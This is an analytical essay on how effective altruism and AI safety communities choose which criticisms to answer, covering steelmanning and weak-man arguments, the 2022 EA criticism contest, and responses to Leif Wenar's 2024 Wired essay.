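# Answering the strongest critics of effective altruism and AI safety

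## What the norm asks, and the arguments for and against it

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the movement around that project. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) lists four areas where its members have concentrated: global health and development, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and AI, and the growth of the movement. Much of the health money goes to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator closely tied to EA that selects them by estimated cost-effectiveness. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. EA donors fund a good deal of it, though many people in AI safety have no connection with EA.

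Effective altruism and AI safety attract a lot of criticism, from academic philosophy to angry posts that thousands of people share. Nobody has time to answer all of it, and many members hold that they should answer the best criticism rather than the weakest or the most widely shared. Some people inside these movements have objected to parts of this norm with decent reasons, even though it hardly seems to need defending. It is also hard to follow in practice.

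### One criticism, handled four ways

Suppose a charity gives water filters to villages and publishes its cost per case of illness prevented. A critic reads the charity's surveys and points out that staff check the filters after three months, but many break within a year, so the true cost per case may be double the published figure. The charity's director has to decide how to respond.

The director could scroll through the comments under the critic's article, find an anonymous reader who thinks the filters contain tracking devices, and post a screenshot to show what the charity's critics are like. This is called nutpicking, which means choosing the most foolish or extreme members of an opposing side and treating them as typical of it. The word dates from August 2006, when the political blogger Kevin Drum held a contest to name the habit of searching comment threads for cranks, and a reader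 called BlueMan won. Drum argued in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking* that if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence of lunacy on the other side, there can't be much lunacy there.

Or the director could explain at length why clean water matters, as though the critic had denied it. That is a straw man, a position that no opponent holds, attributed to one because it is easy to refute. Isaac Watts was already complaining in 1724 about writers who triumph over "images of straw of their own making". The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the exact phrase "straw man" to L. T. Hobhouse's *Theory of Knowledge* of 1896, according to the *steel man* entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words.

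Now suppose the critic had also said, in a closing paragraph, that the charity pays too much rent for its office. Rent is one percent of the budget. If the director points this out and then declares the criticism dealt with, the director has refuted a weak man. A weak man is a poor argument that some opponent does make, treated as if it were the best the other side has. Readers will find this harder to catch than a straw man, because every sentence in the reply is true. Talisse and Aikin identified the tactic in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), and Talisse named it in a magazine article with Yvonne Raley. The abstract of *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) separates the two by distinguishing misrepresenting an opponent's argument from misrepresenting the overall state of a debate by picking a weak opponent. Nutpicking is an example of the second.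 *Nut Picking*, a post on the logic blog The Non Sequitur, describes it as a way of getting an unrepresentative sample to generalize from.

Lastly, the director could improve the criticism by adding a point the critic never thought of. Families who own a filter stop boiling their water, so when the filter fails unnoticed, they drink worse water than they did before the charity arrived. A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can construct, whether or not the opponent stated it. Word Spy's earliest example of the term is a 2003 joke about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into a steel man. The present meaning appears in a 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose readership overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, and by 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger was using "steelmanning" for the practice.

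A viral critique is a criticism that must be addressed because many people share it, however good or bad its argument is. The tracking-device rumour would be one if it reached the villages. Red teaming means deliberately searching for flaws in a plan or belief, often at the request of those who hold it. For example, the director could have paid someone to look for broken filters before any critic did.

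### Why an easy win is worth little

The case for the norm rests on four premises:

1. The director wants to find out whether the filters are as good as the charity reports, and isn't only trying to keep the donors happy.
2. Refuting a critic is evidence for the director's view only if the refutation would have been less likely were the view false.
3. The director can refute a weak criticism almost regardless of whether the view is true.
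4. The director can usually refute a strong criticism if the view is true, and usually can't if it is false.

It follows that a director who wants to learn something should take on the strong criticism. Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Say the director starts out 80% confident. The complaint about rent is one that the director could refute 95% of the time if the charity's figures are right and 90% of the time if they are wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the director's confidence after refuting it:

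(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%

So a complete victory has bought one percentage point. For the complaint about broken filters, let the two chances be 80% and 20%:

| Criticism | Chance of refuting it if the view is right | Chance if the view is wrong | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (rent) | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
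| Strong (broken filters) | 80% | 20% | 94% | 50% |

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything of the kind for a real movement. On these numbers, it would take about 26 victories over weak critics to equal one victory over the strong critic, assuming the 26 criticisms are independent, and weak critics tend to repeat each other. It would also be a mistake to take on the strong critic in order to feel surer, because the director can't expect to come out more confident. The director has a 68% chance of succeeding and ending at 94% confidence, and a 32% chance of failing and ending at 50%, which averages out to the 80% the director began with.

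A criticism can be hard to answer without being strong in the sense meant here. Someone might object that the filters will have terrible effects five hundred years from now. The director couldn't answer this whether the filters were wonderful or useless, so losing that argument would be as uninformative as winning the one about rent.

A second argument for the norm concerns the audience. A commenter under *The weak man*, another post on The Non Sequitur, points out that readers who don't know a debate will assume they have just seen the best opposing argument lose, so they see no reason to wait for a reply. Even a director who knows there are stronger opposing arguments can therefore leave the donors with a false picture without telling them anything untrue.

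### Four objections

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because a movement needs to keep its donors, recruits and friendly officials, and they read newspapers. At the end of 2023 Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* published an article on whether EA could survive the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor behind the fraud at the exchange FTX. A member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote a long reply because people in policy circles around the world repeat what the *Financial Times* prints, and some of those circles had been quite welcoming to EA. The writer also thought that EA's habit of leaving such articles unanswered had harmed it. In an earlier reply, to a column by Kenan Malik in the *Observer*, the same writer had listed three tests for deciding what to answer next. The first was how many people a criticism reaches,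 which favors answering viral critiques. The second was how egregious its claims are, which favors answering bad ones, and the third was whether its arguments are new.

This is a reasonable way to protect a reputation, and specialists in argument allow for it. Aikin and Casey (2014) hold in *Don't Feed The Trolls* that refuting a weak argument can be useful when many people believe it. They think it becomes a fallacy when someone uses the refutation to close the discussion early or to portray the other side as incompetent. The director should answer a rumour about tracking devices if villagers are refusing filters because of it, but shouldn't treat winning that argument as evidence that the filters last. The norm therefore needs the qualification that a criticism's reach is a good reason to reply to it, but not to think that one has learned something from the reply.

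Answering critics also takes time that could go into the work. Elmore (2024), in *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, complains that the movement protects gadflies and punishes doers, and wants criticism to "pay rent" like any other intervention. Dealing with a critic takes hours and lowers morale, and the critic may be wrong, or right about something too small to justify the interruption. Elmore describes the "hot spikies", the feeling of being under attack, which makes a reply seem urgent when it usually isn't. People notice when a project leader ignores a critic, but they don't see the big grant that a discouraged leader never applied for. Consistent with this argument, Elmore ended by warning that replies to comments were very unlikely.

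People commented anyway, and some of the comments were good. One commenter, titotal, observed that scientists have peer review and journalists have fact-checkers, while EA mostly relies on a random reader pointing out errors. Another recalled applying to an FTX-backed fund and being asked about far-fetched risks of a small project while FTX itself was running an enormous fraud. On that view, EA had criticized the wrong people. A third, RobertM, thought that EA gives too much attention to bad criticism and too little to good criticism, and that these faults don't cancel out.

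RobertM's point seems right, and it turns most of Elmore's objection into an argument for the norm. The less time people have, the more it matters which criticisms they answer. On the illustrative numbers, the strong criticism could take twenty times as long to answer as a weak one and still be a better use of time. Elmore's argument does rule out answering everyone. It also carries a risk, because "not worth my time" is the easiest reply to give, and readers can't tell from it whether the criticism is silly or devastating.

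The party under criticism normally decides which criticisms count as "strong", and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Even in good faith, people tend to find an argument strong when it starts from things they already believe, so a movement full of quantitative people will probably conclude that its best critics are the quantitative ones. In the same discussion, titotal reported seeing good criticism dismissed as bad because the two sides had different assumptions. The arithmetic doesn't remove this bias, since the director has to estimate the 80% and the 20% too.

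The remedies all involve someone other than the director. The director could ask the critic which claim matters most, or commit to a choice before anyone drafts a reply. One of Elmore's commenters suggested asking whether a neutral party would find the criticism stronger than average for an EA project. These remedies help, but the director still picks the neutral party, and the objection has no complete answer.

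The last objection is to steelmanning. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls it a useful niche skill that doesn't belong in most arguments. Bensinger would rather people pass the Ideological Turing Test, Bryan Caplan's name for presenting an opponent's views as persuasively as the opponent could. The worry is that I will "improve" your argument into one that makes more sense to me, then answer that instead of yours. *Against steelmanning*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, warns that a steelman can easily turn into a straw man in this way.

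Strengthening someone's argument can also wrong third parties. Aikin and Casey call the harmful kind of strengthening an "iron man". In their example, Leslie Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor in a television interview how his party's refusal to raise taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan's tax increases. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, which is a far more defensible claim but not the one Cantor had made. Stahl had her facts right, but the blogger's version made her look mistaken.

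On the other side, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* compares steelmanning to the way programmers routinely take a colleague's suggestion, fix what's wrong with it, and use it. If a criticism is faulty as stated but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, someone who rebuts only the faulty version won't learn about that weakness. A commenter there proposed that people steelman positions but not persons, which settles most of the disagreement. The director should first state the criticism about broken filters in terms the critic would accept as fair and answer it, since even an excellent answer about unboiled water wouldn't show that the filters last. The director can then raise the problem of unboiled water as their own idea.

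### What one defender left out

Chappell's paper shows how the norm can be difficult to follow. Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, says openly which criticisms the paper won't answer. It responds to objections to four ideas: moral prioritization, earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate more), billionaire philanthropy, and longtermism (the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority). It leaves aside criticism of EA "as it actually exists", which would require discussing the movement's sociology.

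Chappell gives several reasons. He thinks the important question for someone deciding how to live is whether *some* version of EA is worth pursuing, and that doesn't depend on how current EAs behave. He considers it misleading to treat a mistake unrelated to EA's principles as an objection to EA itself, and he often finds the accusations inaccurate anyway. He also suspects that many critics reject the principles, because they are hostile instead of saying that EA is a great idea and suggesting how to do it better. Finally, he finds disagreements about principles more tractable, since he knows how to argue about ethics but not how to argue with someone whose main plan for a better world is to get rid of capitalism.

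These are respectable reasons to write a philosophy paper, but the paper is little help to a reader who wants to know whether to trust the movement. Chappell regards the core principles as close to truisms. If they are, he could defend them equally well whether EA's organizations were good or bad, so by the second premise above, his success is hardly evidence either way about them. In a footnote, he sets aside the question of how reliance on a few billionaire funders might distort the organizations. The paper is dated November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, and a donor or prospective employee might well have put that question first.

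The boundary is also hard to maintain. For example, Chappell answers the complaint that EA can't recognize the need for systemic change with a dilemma. If the critic's total evidence supports systemic change as a better bet than the alternatives, EA principles endorse it. If it doesn't, the critic has no basis for preferring it. This defends the principles pretty well. But a critic may have meant that the people applying them will keep underrating such work. Chappell's response is that he has "every expectation" that large EA grantmakers would fund it if someone showed them compelling evidence, which is a sociological prediction about how grantmakers behave.

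Something similar happens near the end, where Chappell answers the political critique, which judges a movement by its effects. He replies that about $5,000 given to GiveWell's top charities saves a child's life on average, that EA donors give these charities a great deal, and that people who denounce EA have therefore very likely caused many deaths. He argues that critics who judge ideas by their consequences must judge their own denunciations the same way. That is fair, but the same test then applies to the movement's actual record, including any harm its institutions have done.

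Chappell's silence about sociology is considered, but in 2021 a blogger on the EA Forum described a less deliberate kind and thought the movement had grown tired of its critics. In 2013 two people from Charity Navigator, a rival charity evaluator, published an attack that mocked EA as "defective altruism". William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, emailed them to pin down the central disagreement and then published a polite reply in the same outlet. In 2021 Phil Torres published an essay attacking longtermism in the magazine *Current Affairs*. The blogger thought this essay was flawed but better than the 2013 attack in every respect. If that is right, MacAskill answered the weaker critics more fully, because the blogger could find only a couple of forum comments in which he touched on Torres's points.

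The blogger sympathized, because he had found it exhausting to keep up a friendly argument with just one critic. But he worried about the next stage, when members turn the standard objections into jokes and forget the answers. By then, no one checks whether an objection that was wrong when the joke began has since become right. Commenters disputed the example. Others had answered Torres, some at length, and the commenters saw no reason for MacAskill to engage with an essay that made personal accusations. The blogger admitted that he had drafted the post in about an hour, without evidence for its general claims about movements.

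Chappell sees the opposite fault. In a comment on Elmore's post he complains of "performative open-mindedness", meaning that EAs welcome attacks on EA and scold anyone who rebuts them, more or less regardless of content. He says an early draft of his own paper got this treatment. Both observers could be right, since a movement can be too soft on some critics and deaf to others. General impressions won't show which critics get which treatment, and for that one has to look at particular episodes, such as the 2022 contest that paid for criticism of EA, the replies to Leif Wenar's 2024 essay in *Wired*, or the letters by Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the 2026 dispute over AI safety. Four questions can be put to each:

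1. Which criticism did the movement's members choose to answer, out of those available?
2. Who judged how strong it was, and what did that person stand to lose?
3. Did anyone answer its best claim, in the sense the critic intended?
4. What changed afterwards? In the example, failing to answer the strong critic takes the director from 80% to 50%, and a drop like that ought to show up in what the charity does next.

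## The 2022 contest that paid for criticism of effective altruism

The 2022 contest's organizers had to say what good criticism looks like before seeing any entries. They did so publicly, so readers can check both their criteria and the entries that won prizes.

### The rules and the judges

Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad ran the contest from 1 June to 1 September 2022, having proposed it on 25 March in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*. Vaintrob worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum; Moorhouse at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Teperowski Monrad at the donor advisory group Effective Giving. They planned to give away $100,000 in prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and said they might add a single $100,000 prize for work likely to change EA's course very significantly. They reasoned that a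 company that makes no profit eventually fails, while a charity can keep raising money without achieving much, so charities need critics to provide some of the feedback that companies get from prices.

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) proposed to reward entries according to how far they changed a judge's mind about something important. They also listed seven virtues that the judges would look for, though an entry didn't need all seven. An entry should be critical, important, novel, focused on a few specific targets, and aware of existing replies. It should also be open about its evidence and its author's confidence, and constructive, ideally recommending "some specific, realistic action or change of belief".

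A commenter on the March post pointed out that the word "critical" would give someone who began unsure about an idea a financial reason to end up against it. Moorhouse agreed, and the final rules let a writer win even after investigating a claim and finding it broadly correct.

The organizers suggested formats such as checking facts, evaluating an organization, red teaming a plan, and steelmanning outside critics for an EA audience. They discouraged personal attacks and diatribes, and cautioned against criticizing a specific person's actions or motives, especially without asking them first.

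The original panel had thirteen members, including the three organizers. Three worked at CEA and a fourth sat on its board. Another was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder. A commenter asked for judges from outside the movement, since outsiders seemed most likely to see its blind spots. Moorhouse said that using insiders showed that important EA organizations took the contest seriously, and that people who knew the work could tell which criticisms EA had underrated. The second is a good reason, but it doesn't remove the problem that people in EA were choosing their own strongest critics. Judges could recuse themselves from an entry about their own employer, but they couldn't realistically do so for an entry about EA itself.

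### What won

The contest drew 341 entries. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them, with $65,000 going to the top prizes, $35,000 to seven runners-up and $20,000 to twenty honorable mentions. These awards account for all the money, so nobody won the $100,000 prize for changing EA's course.

Alex Bates, a relative outsider to EA, won $25,000 for two linked entries on GiveWell. Bates rebuilt the spreadsheets that GiveWell uses to estimate how much good a charity does per dollar, and found that they mostly use single best guesses. Health economists would normally also model how wrong each guess might be, and how far the errors could change the answer. Bates called the omission an extremely severe error. Some judges thought this was too strong, because it wasn't clear that fixing the omission should change which charities GiveWell recommends.

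Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which many people in AI safety used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with various biological quantities, the largest being all the computation that evolution did in producing human brains. This was meant as a kind of upper bound, since with that much computing power one could search for intelligence as evolution did. Lin objected that nobody knew how to specify a set of possible programs that contained a suitable one and was also practical to search, so the evolutionary figure might not be an upper bound.

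Among the runners-up, Nuño Sempere examined $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform in the United States and estimated that it had done less good than the funder's grants in global health. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, described a move he called "EA judo". A critic shows that EA is doing something badly, and an EA replies that fixing it would make EA more effective, so the criticism has only strengthened the case for EA. (Chappell's answer about systemic change, in the previous section, is a fair example.)

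One judge read 170 entries and reported finding dozens of new points, but said most entrants repeated the same criticisms, some of which dated back to 2011. The repetition could mean that EA ignores its critics, that critics don't read one another, or that there are only so many things to say. Academics in particular tended to attack a version of EA that had largely ceased to exist, from before its turn towards the long-term future, and some criticized only a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Singer. The judge thought one old complaint was still right, that EAs know the choice between causes depends on very uncertain philosophy but don't act accordingly.

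### Mowshowitz's case against the contest

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered a long criticism of the contest itself. He began by saying that he was glad it existed, thought the prize money was good, and liked the idea of paying people for changing minds. But he complained that the organizers used the rest of the announcement to tell entrants to soften their criticism.

He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organizers had treated as settled. They included the claims that utilitarianism is right, that suffering is what makes things bad, that what matters can be measured, that people should plan their lives around their impact, and that it is good to recruit others to EA. He strongly supported a few, such as caring about what works and about human extinction, but strongly disagreed with 13.

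The argument for why the contest would screen out criticism of these assumptions goes roughly like this:

1. If the aim is to change minds, the judges can simply ask themselves whether an entry changed theirs. Looking for seven other virtues as well means that an entry could change minds and still lose marks.
2. The organizers defined "important" as mattering to EA's ability to do the most good "as a movement". A critic who thinks that doing the most good is the wrong aim, or that people would do it better outside EA, is off topic from the start.
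3. Asking for constructive entries penalizes someone who can show that a plan will fail but has no replacement. A red team's job is to find the failure, and repairing it is a different job.
4. The suggested formats are mostly suited to local problems. Somebody with a fundamental objection of their own wouldn't find an obvious place for it on the list.
5. The judges all belonged to the movement, and a critic with bad news for insiders would notice that.

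Some of this criticism has little support. Mowshowitz admitted that a literal reading of the announcement often didn't support him, and said he was describing how people would hear it. He took the word "requirements" as a sign that the seven virtues were compulsory, but the word comes from an answer telling entrants that they weren't. He also complained that the organizers used most of their description of "critical" to assure people that they needn't disagree with anything. But they had added that assurance because of the earlier worry about paying people to be negative, and it's hard to see how any wording could have satisfied both sides.

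The third step is much better, and the results gave it some support. One panelist speculated afterwards that the more an entry attacked EA's foundations, the less it tended to offer clear recommendations. If that's right, rewarding recommendations disadvantages fundamental criticism even when the judges are fair. The judges noted as a weakness that Nielsen had proposed no alternative to EA, and they said something similar about Mowshowitz, who got an honorable mention and $1,000. So rewarding recommendations did disadvantage fundamental criticism, but it didn't exclude all of it. It may have had more effect on people who never entered. At least two would-be critics later said they had held back partly because they doubted a fundamental critique would be welcome.

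It's less clear that the contest's wording was to blame, because EAs had softened their criticism long before anyone offered them money for it. In 2013 Ben Kuhn, who ran an EA student group at Harvard, set out to write a "hypothetical apostasy", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for making the best case you can against your own strongest belief. No panel was judging his work, but by the time he published *A critique of effective altruism*, he had decided that more moderate and plausible criticisms would be more productive. The post is still fairly harsh. Kuhn argued that GiveWell recommended health charities because health was the only area with enough data, and that EAs were "pretending to actually try". He also thought it a huge red flag that nobody else inside the movement had written a substantial critique.

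### Alexander's reply

Mowshowitz thought that EA welcomes small criticisms to avoid large ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022) that the opposite was true.

His main example is psychiatry, his own profession. The program of the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting was full of sessions on psychiatry's racism, sexism and neglect of social causes. According to Alexander, psychiatrists there will agree enthusiastically if you tell them that the whole field is systemically racist and that the true problem is capitalism, but you will start a fight if you ask why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. Ordinary, or racemic, ketamine is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and esketamine is one of the two, sold as a separate drug. The question is small and technical and doesn't challenge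 psychiatry's foundations, but it suggests that the individual psychiatrist is letting patients down, and that doing better would mean learning to use an unfamiliar drug and taking some professional risk.

Alexander then compared two criticisms of EA. One was a post arguing, among other things, that EAs think too individualistically and should learn from cultures that see people as interdependent. The other was Sempere's review of the criminal justice grants. Alexander could have guessed the post's conclusion before reading it, but not the review's. He could name people who would lose status if Sempere was right, but nobody who would if the post was right. Sempere's review also suggested a specific action, which was to end the program or, since Open Philanthropy had already ended it, to find out why that took so long. The replies to Sempere were polite, but Alexander thought the review had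 made people uncomfortable.

He accepted that a movement might need to rethink its foundations, but he thought this happens when enough specific failures pile up, like Newton's theory of gravity getting the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. Until then, he thought critics should record the failures and not demand a new theory that nobody has yet.

Alexander is surely right that people enjoy criticism that doesn't require them to do anything. But one of his two EA examples is sweeping and vague while the other is narrow and precise, so comparing them can't show which difference made people uncomfortable. Mowshowitz made a related point in a reply that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. He thought the conference sessions were a performance, and that someone who seriously questioned psychiatry as a whole would get funny looks and no answer.

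A reader supplied some criticisms that were sweeping but specific enough to be true or false. For example, foreign aid can prop up violent or corrupt governments and stifle local attempts to do the same work. If true, these criticisms would matter far more than one bad grant program. Alexander agreed that they were good criticisms "to some degree", but answered that people had discussed them many times and that anyone still in EA must have some reason for rejecting them. That fairly describes how movements work, but it also sounds like the tiredness with old objections that the EA Forum blogger worried about in 2021.

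The most useful correction came from someone who had reviewed *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a book about a failed development project in Lesotho, for Alexander's blog. The reviewer explained that general complaints about development work often summarize many specific failures. Specialists know those cases, but outsiders hear only the general complaint, and telling people to "read these eleven books" doesn't make a good forum post. Alexander agreed with all of this. Other readers objected to the Mercury example, because Einstein reached relativity mostly through thought experiments about light and used Mercury later to persuade other physicists.

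By Alexander's test, which is a good one, criticism is too comfortable if no one in particular would have to act on it. Mowshowitz is right that the contest made it harder to submit criticism that would require everyone in EA to act.

### The critics who stayed away

One of Alexander's readers compared the contest to the Catholic Church asking people to point out its sins, with cardinals as judges and the teachings of Jesus as the standard. Alexander replied with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism. The pastor hopes to hear that he sings off-key or that the picnic needs more food, but someone tells him there is no God. Alexander thought the pastor could reasonably set this aside, provided he had said what kind of criticism he wanted and had at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists.

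The comparison is a good one, but the contest only half meets its first condition. The organizers welcomed broad criticisms of EA but told entrants that focused ones were more likely to be new. Someone later complained on the Forum that the contest hadn't really been about criticism of EA. They went through the 31 winners looking for anything that a skeptical outsider might say, or that might make a member think of leaving, and found four. These included Nielsen's essay and Tyler Alterman's account of how devoting his whole life to EA had harmed him. The count seems a little strict, because it leaves out an entry on why EA's habit of valuing each extra dollar separately goes wrong for some kinds of project, and another on whether risk aversion undermines the case for longtermism. But even on a generous count, most of the prize money went to people who were helping EA do what it already wanted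 to do.

Another Forum member distinguished critics who think EA should reform itself, for example because it is too centralized or too dependent on a few donors, from critics who think EA is wrong and the world would be better without it. If EA accepted the second view, it would stop being EA, which explains why members resist the view but doesn't make it false. The distinction also explains who entered the contest, since, as one of the judges, a leftist who isn't a utilitarian, remarked, there's little reason to improve a movement that you think should disappear. The judge liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, who might well have picked different winners. Leif Wenar, the subject of the next section, wrote his attack for a magazine rather than for a prize.

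EAs can too easily dismiss hostile critics as missing the point. *Going more meta on EA criticism* compares these critics to people who tell a firefighter outside a burning house that he has no friends outside the fire station. A commenter replied that the comparison assumes there is a fire. Critics who think EA has the wrong idea of what matters dispute that assumption, though the commenter wished they would say so plainly.

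The experience of the philosopher David Thorstad is some evidence that EAs can listen to serious opposition. He writes a blog called *Ineffective Altruism*, and one of his papers won an honorable mention in the contest. Thorstad says that EAs regularly invite him to speak, read his criticisms to the end, and if anything prefer the dense ones. He finds them more open to critics than many of his other communities, including academic ones. He also says that he has sometimes been frightened, that he has to adjust how he speaks to be heard, and that he can't speak for critics who raise other kinds of objection. That last qualification matters because Thorstad argues the way EAs like to, with models and careful premises.

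### What the entries changed

The clearest effects were at GiveWell. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, another charity evaluator, argued that GiveWell had overestimated the value of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell had assumed that the later gains in income stay constant over a person's working life, but the researchers thought the gains fade. Their critique won an honorable mention in the EA contest. Arjmand (2022), in *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*, wrote that the critique would probably cut GiveWell's estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, and that this would have affected between $2 million and $8 million in funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000, twenty times what the EA contest had paid.

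The same criticism helped prompt GiveWell to run its own contest in the autumn of 2022, limited to its cost-effectiveness estimates. It drew 49 entries, and staff listed 100 separate suggestions from them to track. Bates's review of the spreadsheets, which had won a top prize in the EA contest, got an honorable mention in this one. Noah Haber won one of the two first prizes for an entry on the same weakness. Haber argued that if you rank programs by best guess, you will tend to pick those whose estimates happen to be too high, and that the most uncertain estimates can be too high by the largest margin. Arjmand wrote that Haber's entry might change how GiveWell accounts for uncertainty, but that GiveWell wasn't sure it should adopt the full modeling Haber recommended. The contest as a whole might move some money between programs, but was unlikely to add or remove any recommended charity.

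In 2023 GiveWell's own staff red-teamed its four top charities. Clark (2025), in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reported four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. For instance, GiveWell had done too little research into whether people who got bed nets or vaccines from its charities would have got them elsewhere. By GiveWell's rough estimate, the exercise led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it otherwise wouldn't have made, and to withhold about $20 million that it otherwise would have granted, out of roughly $340 million. The exercise, which the 2022 contests may have encouraged, had several times the effect of the deworming critique.

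Outside GiveWell, it's hard to find anything as definite. The judge who read 170 entries had been vegan for ten years, and said that an entry on vegan nutrition had convinced them that EA had got its message on diet wrong and plausibly done some harm. The same judge argued that fundamental criticism changes readers too slowly for anyone to notice, over about three years, and leaves no trace of where the change came from. This may be true, but someone could defend a contest that had achieved nothing in the same way. Before the results came out, one entrant suggested asking the large EA organizations and the winning authors whether anything had changed, to see if the exercise had been "kabuki theater". The organizers don't seem to have published such a review.

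There is no sign of a second contest either. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, paid for the prizes, so FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed the funder and probably made a repeat less likely. Someone who later asked on the Forum about more prizes understood that the contest had been shut down because of its FTX funding, but the organizers had announced the winners by early October, so the collapse can't have cut it short.

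One entry that didn't win, written under the name Sven Rone, was about that funder. Rone argued that EA's reliance on Sam Bankman-Fried's money gave it a reason to adopt views that suited him, and that the EA careers organization 80,000 Hours had a conflict of interest when it praised him. Rone didn't allege fraud, and no outsider could have been expected to prove it. A judge disagreed with some of the essay's claims but listed it as worth reading and called the underlying risk important. There's no evidence that FTX's money influenced the decision. Still, the organizers had cautioned entrants against questioning a specific individual's motives, which would have been hard to avoid in a warning about Bankman-Fried.

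## Leif Wenar's 2024 Wired essay and the replies to it

On 27 March 2024, the day before a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to prison, *Wired* published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" by Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford. Wenar wasn't writing for a prize, and he ignored much of what the 2022 contest's organizers had asked of critics. He attacked people by name, guessed at their motives and was sarcastic throughout. Several prominent philosophers shared the essay, so EAs had a reason to respond whatever they thought of its arguments. Wenar's many claims varied widely in quality, and everyone who replied had to decide which ones to answer.

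### The better claims and the worse ones

Wenar compared aid to prescription drugs, which doctors rightly prescribe despite known side effects. His complaint was that EAs talk as if aid had no side effects, not that aid fails. His most vivid example came from GiveWell's report on a vaccination charity. The report mentions armed men attacking places where the charity's money was kept, and a bandit who killed two people and kidnapped two children while looking for the money. Wenar wrote that GiveWell's calculations leave out these deaths. He thought an honest front page would show both the deaths GiveWell believes it has caused and the lives it believes it has saved.

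Wenar also accused EAs of publishing precise numbers on thin evidence. William MacAskill had written that $3,000 given to the Clean Air Task Force, a lobbying group, would cut carbon emissions by 3,000 metric tons a year. Wenar traced this figure to a report whose author had asked the group's staff, some of its funders and some unnamed people how well its best campaigns had worked. The author then combined their answers with best guesses, using a method he was "not completely confident" in.

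Wenar's third serious claim was that donors should hand some of their power to the poor people they set out to help, and answer to them for the results. If a charity harms a family in Malawi, the family can't fire the charity's donors. The contest's organizers had similarly observed that charities don't get the feedback that companies get from prices.

The rest was much weaker. Wenar described haranguing Toby Ord, another of EA's founders, over dinner, and claimed to know that the man behind Ord's "glazed eyes" wanted to be the hero. He also said that no competent philosopher could have written MacAskill's sentence "As I use the term, altruism simply means improving the lives of others". He pointed out that Sweeney Todd would be an altruist on that definition, because Londoners enjoyed the pies he made out of his victims. But MacAskill was explaining how he would use the word in his book,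 which is why the sentence begins "As I use the term".

Wenar had been more careful in his 2011 book chapter, "Poverty Is No Pond". He argued that Peter Singer's comparison of giving aid to pulling a drowning child out of a shallow pond misleads donors. Someone at the pond can see the child and knows that wading in will help, but a donor can't easily find out how a donation will affect people's lives after it passes through several organizations. EAs who disliked the *Wired* essay still called the chapter thoughtful, though one noted that Wenar had asked aid workers in 2011 to admit more uncertainty and now mocked GiveWell for hedging.

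Arden (2024), in *[Linkpost] Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, shared the essay on LessWrong and at first praised it for showing that EA's failures weren't isolated incidents. Arden, a student who had talked with Wenar and found him kind and thoughtful, later decided there was probably not much reason to read it. The post's only commenter thought almost everything in the essay was wrong or mean-spirited, except for its point about how thin some of GiveWell's evidence is. The commenter considered that point correct and important, writing that "one bullseye is worth any number of missed shots", but didn't blame GiveWell, which they said was almost alone in discussing its own limitations openly.

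### What the replies took up

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, also known as Omnizoid, wrote one of the longest replies, *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism*. It defends MacAskill's definition, ridicules Wenar's mind-reading, and argues that anyone can list a program's downsides, while serious researchers weigh them against its benefits. Most of these points are right, though some were easy to make.

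The climate figure was harder to defend. Bentham's Bulldog answered Wenar's side remark that the report's author had no obvious experience in climate or energy by saying that the author had written hundreds of pages on climate change. That is a fair defense of the author, but it doesn't show that interviews with a lobbying group's staff and funders can support an estimate of a dollar per ton.

Wenar was right on this point, and people who work on climate conceded it on the EA Forum. One called the report a terrible basis for the figure. Another, from Founders Pledge, which produced the report, agreed that MacAskill shouldn't have used it as his main evidence and recalled advising him against it. Founders Pledge hadn't relied on the estimate since at least 2020, about two years before MacAskill's book came out.

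GiveWell posted a version of its response to *Wired*'s request for comment. It said that its research does consider downsides, that most or all of Wenar's information was on its own website, and that some of what he wrote was misleading or inaccurate. The first two points don't quite answer his complaint about the bandit, which was that GiveWell hadn't subtracted the killings it had disclosed.

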